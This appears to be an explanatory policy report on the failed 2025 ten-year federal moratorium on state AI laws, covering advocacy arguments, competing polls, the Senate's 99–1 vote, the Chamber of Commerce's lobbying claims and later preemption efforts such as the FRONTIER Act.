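The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, warned that people would have no redress if an AI system denied them life-saving care or someone made intimate images of them without consent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the statement. The warning about images was too strong, because the moratorium would not have affected the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act.

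Child safety groups often cited chatbots instead. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, pointed to a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users, and to state laws requiring "AI companions" to disclose that they are not human. Other conservative opponents included the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which called the moratorium "unfathomably reckless", according to Tech Oversight's *Big Tech's Lobbying Blitz*. Their opposition gave Republican senators a reason to vote against the measure that was unrelated to wanting more business regulation.

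### The AI safety argument

People concerned about the dangers of more capable AI objected mainly to the moratorium's length. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in The New York Times on June 5 that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year ban. Quartz reported that he believed AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that in ten years "all bets are off". Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

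The governors mostly defended laws their states had already passed, while the safety argument was more about future laws. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaign on AI risks, were among the groups behind the May 19 letter, which warned that AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons. If researchers had found clear evidence of such a danger in 2028, a state could still have prosecuted someone who built a weapon. But it would have had to wait until 2035 to enforce a civil law requiring AI developers to test their models for that danger.

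Safety advocates also objected that Congress would stop the states before it had any rules of its own. Amodei called this "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he called the motives behind the moratorium "understandable" and did not defend the patchwork of state laws, but he wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard instead. The moratorium would have shielded Anthropic from state rules, so he was arguing against at least the company's short-term commercial interest.

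Brad Carson, the president of ARI, took a similar position. He told MacKenzie's readers that there was "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal AI framework at the same time. He therefore disagreed with the Chamber more about when Congress should preempt state AI laws than about whether it ever should. The Chamber wanted to suspend those laws first and give Congress time to decide what should follow.

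Supporters replied that the extra time would lead to better laws. The seven small-business groups wrote that the moratorium "does not delay responsible regulation" but gives policymakers time to gather data and consult the people affected. The speed of AI's development can also support their side, because a state that regulates early may base its rules on systems that soon become outdated. Companies may then have to follow those rules for years before the legislature revises them.

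The moratorium's effect on safety would have depended largely on whether Congress passed a strong federal law while it was in force. A law within a year or two would have kept the harm small, but if Congress had done nothing, the states would have been unable to fill the gap for the rest of the decade. Ending the moratorium early would have required a new act of Congress, so delay would have favoured those who wanted no rules. Given Congress's record on AI laws, the safety advocates had the stronger argument about timing.

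### What the polls measured

Groups on both sides commissioned polls and got very different results because they asked different questions. The simplest question came from the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. On June 18, the polling firm YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation that "would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. The question included no arguments for either side, but it left out the exception for general laws and the choice about broadband money. The word "block" may also have put off some people who would have accepted a "pause".

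The Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the moratorium, repeated its poll that November, when supporters were trying to add preemption to a military spending bill. In the new *Poll*, 57% were opposed and 19% in favour, almost the same result as before.

In an earlier survey of 1,022 voters, 59% opposed including the ten-year provision in the budget bill, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigned against the measure, commissioned the poll from Echelon Insights. It also publicised a figure of 81%, the share who agreed that AI's advances are exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That statement includes an argument against the moratorium, so the 59% is the better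 measure.

TechNet, a technology industry group, seemed to find the opposite. For TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), Morning Consult asked 2,065 registered voters on June 3 and 4 to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and 50 states each requiring their own. Voters preferred the national policy by 71% to 29%. Morning Consult then asked about competition with China, start-ups and the burden of 50 sets of laws, mostly in terms favourable to a national standard. When it repeated the first question at the end, support had risen to 76%.

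TechNet also overstated one of its poll results. It reported that 69% of voters agreed that a patchwork of state laws would "entrench big AI developers", but the question was only whether fifty changing sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI.

The larger problem is that Morning Consult never asked about a moratorium or mentioned that Congress might suspend state laws for ten years without passing a national policy. Even in this poll, 70% agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". In the Common Sense Media survey, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Someone could prefer a national policy, as most of TechNet's respondents did, and still oppose a bill that did not contain one.

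## Why did the Senate vote 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and what did that settle?

At the end of June 2025, the parliamentarian had approved the moratorium, but Republican support for it was not secure. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that four Republican senators had vocally opposed it since the Senate began debating the budget bill. Some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws, Axios reported, and some disliked putting popular broadband grants at risk.

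Removing a provision by amendment takes a simple majority, so four Republican opponents were enough to remove the moratorium if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus also voted to remove it. Together they would have 51 votes.

The House was a problem too, because it had to approve any changes the Senate made. It had passed the original bill by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, and other members now refused to support a final bill that contained the moratorium. *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* (Kohler, 2025) reports that the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, also opposed the moratorium. Republican leaders would have put their tax cuts at risk by keeping it.

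### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Cruz tried to win over one of the four, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn did not initially support the moratorium, contrary to some accounts. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports that on June 18 she had joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee in an online discussion of how it would leave consumers exposed. She supported only a revised version, and for less than a day.

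That version cut the moratorium from ten years to five but kept the link to broadband money. It exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, and the exemption seemed to cover Tennessee's 2024 law against AI imitations of artists. Cruz said President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement".

A state law qualified for the exemptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. On June 30, more than 130 groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that this condition nullified the exemptions. Tennessee's legislators had written their law because AI tools could copy an artist's voice, so it burdened AI more than other technology, as did many newer child safety laws.

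The wording supported the groups' argument. Even if a state had persuaded a judge that the burden was justified, and so not "undue", it would still have had to show that the burden was not "disproportionate". An unusually wide range of groups signed the letter, from Greenpeace USA and the NAACP to the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy.

Two of their other points should also have worried the Chamber. They wrote that because there was only $500 million to share, many states would turn the money down and keep their laws, leaving the patchwork of state laws in place. They also warned that temporary bans can become permanent. In 2016, Congress made permanent the internet tax ban that supporters of the moratorium had cited as a precedent.

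The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected the new wording to produce many lawsuits and a different kind of patchwork. Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that protects online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

Blackburn abandoned the deal within 24 hours. In a statement printed in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law.

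On the Senate floor on July 1, Blackburn said more bluntly, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." She listed bills on privacy and AI that Congress had failed to pass while states passed their own. The Chamber had argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a national law, but Blackburn evidently did not expect Congress to write one.

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced an amendment on June 30 to remove the moratorium. Cantwell now offered the same amendment with Blackburn, joined by Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. The Senate took up the amendment early on July 1, during a 27-hour "vote-a-rama", the series of amendment votes before the final vote on a reconciliation bill.

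Cruz said he regretted that he and Blackburn had not reached an agreement, and suggested adopting her amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and the amendment passed 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own measure and blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of the deal.

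The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted it on July 3 by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day.

### What the margin measures

Cantwell interpreted the vote as a judgment on the policy, saying the Senate had come together "to say that we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". If she was right, nearly every senator had rejected federal preemption of state AI laws, or at least this form of it.

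Cruz's vote is the best reason to doubt that the 99–1 count measured opposition to the moratorium. He had spent weeks rewriting it to get it through the Senate, and he still wanted it when he voted to strike it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the provision was going to lose. Its supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it, and they would have had to defend that vote at home against governors and parents' groups. The Senate would not have recorded a count if Blackburn had accepted a voice vote.

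Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, reached a similar view for the Center for American Progress. She attributed the lopsided vote to the way Cruz had drafted the moratorium to fit the reconciliation rules, rather than to near-unanimous opposition to blocking state AI laws. Her reading is more credible because her think tank had campaigned against the measure and could easily have claimed a landslide. She was also warning allies against complacency, since House Republicans were then preparing a second attempt.

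Her explanation accounts for the confusion over broadband money and the burden condition in the final deal, but not for the 17 Republican governors, who objected to suspending state laws while Congress had nothing to put in their place. Better drafting would not have satisfied them. Kohler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, put more weight on this "collapse of majority-party support". He concluded that the moratorium had failed "for now" and stressed how close it had come to becoming law.

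The vote shows that the moratorium had lost its majority and that almost no senator wanted to be seen defending it. Senators were not voting on a federal AI law, so the result does not show how many would have accepted preemption as part of one. Blackburn herself wanted Congress to preempt some state laws, provided it passed protections first.

Legally, the vote settled only that the budget act would not restrict state AI laws. Congress could still try again, and Brett Guthrie, the House chairman whose committee had drafted the original ban, said after the vote that "we're still gonna work it". Outside the budget reconciliation process, however, supporters would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

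### Did the Chamber win the House vote?

In its account of its 2025 work, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that it had "pursued and won House passage" of the moratorium. Little in the public record supports the word "won". C_TEC's agenda for the year, *CTEC 2025 Technology Priorities*, called for "strong preemption" in a national privacy law, which was an old position. The Chamber's first known public statement for the moratorium was Richards's testimony on June 5, two weeks after the House vote. MLex's *US Chamber of Commerce backs plan for 10-year state AI law moratorium* (2025) reported the Chamber's support as news on June 9.

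Lobbyists do much of their work in private, and some of the Chamber's staff probably discussed the provision with Guthrie's committee that spring. Lobbying reports do not give the dates of meetings, so they can't show whether any such conversations took place before or after May 22.

It is also hard to say what winning would have meant, because House members had no separate floor vote on the moratorium. They voted on a huge package of tax and spending measures, which most Republicans would presumably have supported with or without the moratorium. The committee had made the real decision earlier, when it put the ban in its May 11 draft and kept it there.

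A letter or email from the Chamber proposing the ban before that date would be good evidence of influence. So would a statement from a committee aide that the Chamber had supplied the idea or the text, or from a member who had wanted the ban removed but changed their mind after hearing from a local chamber. The bill passed by one vote, so a lobby that kept one wavering member's support could fairly claim to have made a difference, but the Chamber named no such member. Richards and Guthrie both made the argument about government computers, but Guthrie made it first, so it does not show that the Chamber shaped the House text.

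The Chamber also took credit for a policy in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, writing that it had "successfully advocated" for the federal government to consider states' AI regulations when it decides on funding. The policy suits the Chamber's aims, but Cruz had tied federal money to state AI laws on June 5, before the Chamber sent its letter to the Senate. According to Alvarez, large AI companies and their trade associations had also asked the White House for preemption in their submissions on the plan. The Chamber did not mention state laws in the introduction to its submission.

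To support this claim, the Chamber would need to show that it proposed the funding policy before the plan came out, or that an official involved in writing the plan credited it. Without either, it is safer to describe the Chamber as one of several groups lobbying for similar policies. Its summary of the year is also not a careful document. It cites the Chamber's 77% survey figure as "proving" harm from a patchwork of state laws, although the survey question was about limits on AI.

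### New attempts at preemption

After the Senate vote, the Chamber took its case to federal agencies. In comments to the Federal Communications Commission, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that sweeping state AI laws would discourage investment in AI and broadband. It again relied on the Common Sense Institute's projections for Colorado.

Republicans in Congress looked for another bill to carry preemption. In mid-November 2025, House leaders considered the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump himself asked for the provision, and dozens of state attorneys general again wrote to oppose it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Congress left it out of the final bill. Neither the Byrd rule nor a broadband condition was involved this time,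 which suggests that the drafting problems Alvarez described were not the only obstacle.

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the part of the broadband money not needed for building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast. This revived a version of Cruz's funding condition five months after the Senate had removed it. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the task force would have to persuade judges to strike them down one at a time.

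The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the order the same day, but said Congress still had to "make permanent a clear, consistent national policy". A later president could withdraw the order, so a business planning several years ahead could not rely on it. In C_TEC's priorities for 2026, Crenshaw asked Congress to stop states from "enacting sweeping AI laws that impact other states". He put the losses from the patchwork of state laws at over $50 billion in GDP and a quarter of a million jobs. In November the Chamber had modeled a similar loss of GDP, but a loss of 713,000 jobs.

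On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) applauded as a way "to prevent a 50-state patchwork". By June the Chamber was describing the law it wanted in more detail. In *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, Durbin (2026) told a House subcommittee that AI rules should depend on risk, with lighter rules for routine business analysis tools than for tools used in decisions about healthcare, housing or employment. He also repeated the Chamber's older advice to rely on existing law first.

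Durbin also endorsed the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill that would set a single national standard and let people opt out of certain AI-driven decisions. The moratorium would have suspended similar rights in state privacy laws without replacing them. The Chamber's support for the bill is much easier to defend because the bill would provide a federal substitute.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed AI bill in the House came from Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in 2025, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They narrowed it after seven weeks of comments and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan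 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The bill applies only to developers of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), all these developers would have to report serious safety incidents. The larger ones would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and undergo an independent audit each year. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

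In return, the July version barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the same areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It targeted laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which regulate developers of the most advanced models. It exempted generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on how businesses use AI.

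That last exception matters for the Chamber's argument about small firms. A restaurant or an accountant does not train frontier models but may well use AI to screen job applicants. Illinois's hiring law regulates employers' use of AI, so the exception would have preserved it, although the moratorium would probably have suspended it. Even in its July form, the bill would have done little for the "mom-and-pop shops" that Richards had said he was defending.

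Some people who had fought or criticised the moratorium praised the new bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had helped lead the June 30 letter, called it "very much a step in the right direction" in Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Charlie Bullock, who had written critically about the moratorium's text, called the bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced. Both still wanted changes. Their reaction supports the view that much of the resistance in 2025 was to preemption without federal rules.

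The sponsors then moved further towards the states. On November 19, 2026, after an election that gave Democrats the next House majority, Trahan published a summary in which she changed the clause to "floor preemption", meaning that the federal rules would be a minimum and any state law more protective than the bill would stand. By November 29 she had not released the full text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

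A federal floor would guarantee some protection everywhere, but it would not give companies the single set of rules that the Chamber has asked for. A developer could comply with the federal law and still face stricter duties in California or New York. But the differences between states could be small if states chose not to go beyond the federal rules.

The Chamber does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. It was not among the supporters Trahan quoted in July, and no title in a list of the Chamber's publications from that month mentions the bill. The list does include comments on rules for Colorado's replacement AI law. In *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), the Chamber's August letter about children's online safety, Crenshaw asked Cruz and Cantwell for a single national standard there too. Blackburn had refused to give up state laws on child safety.

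### Back to local rules

Without a moratorium that also binds cities, the Chamber has had to argue against local bills individually. In October 2026, Tomkowitz, a senior director at C_TEC, submitted testimony to the New York City Council on a package of ten AI proposals, warning that a "uniquely expansive" city regime could conflict with other governments' rules and discourage investment (Tomkowitz, 2026).

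Tomkowitz's objections were more specific than those in the Chamber's 2025 campaign. He argued that a proposal requiring an outside body to validate AI systems before anyone could sell or use them could cover low-risk software along with dangerous systems. He also opposed lawsuits by individuals and bounties for whistleblowers. But he supported emergency planning and legal protection for employees who report public safety concerns in good faith, and he backed the aim of making AI incidents more transparent, with enough time for companies to check the facts.

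Speaking for the Chamber, Tomkowitz also suggested that the council might not need its bills because New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to preempt that law, among others.
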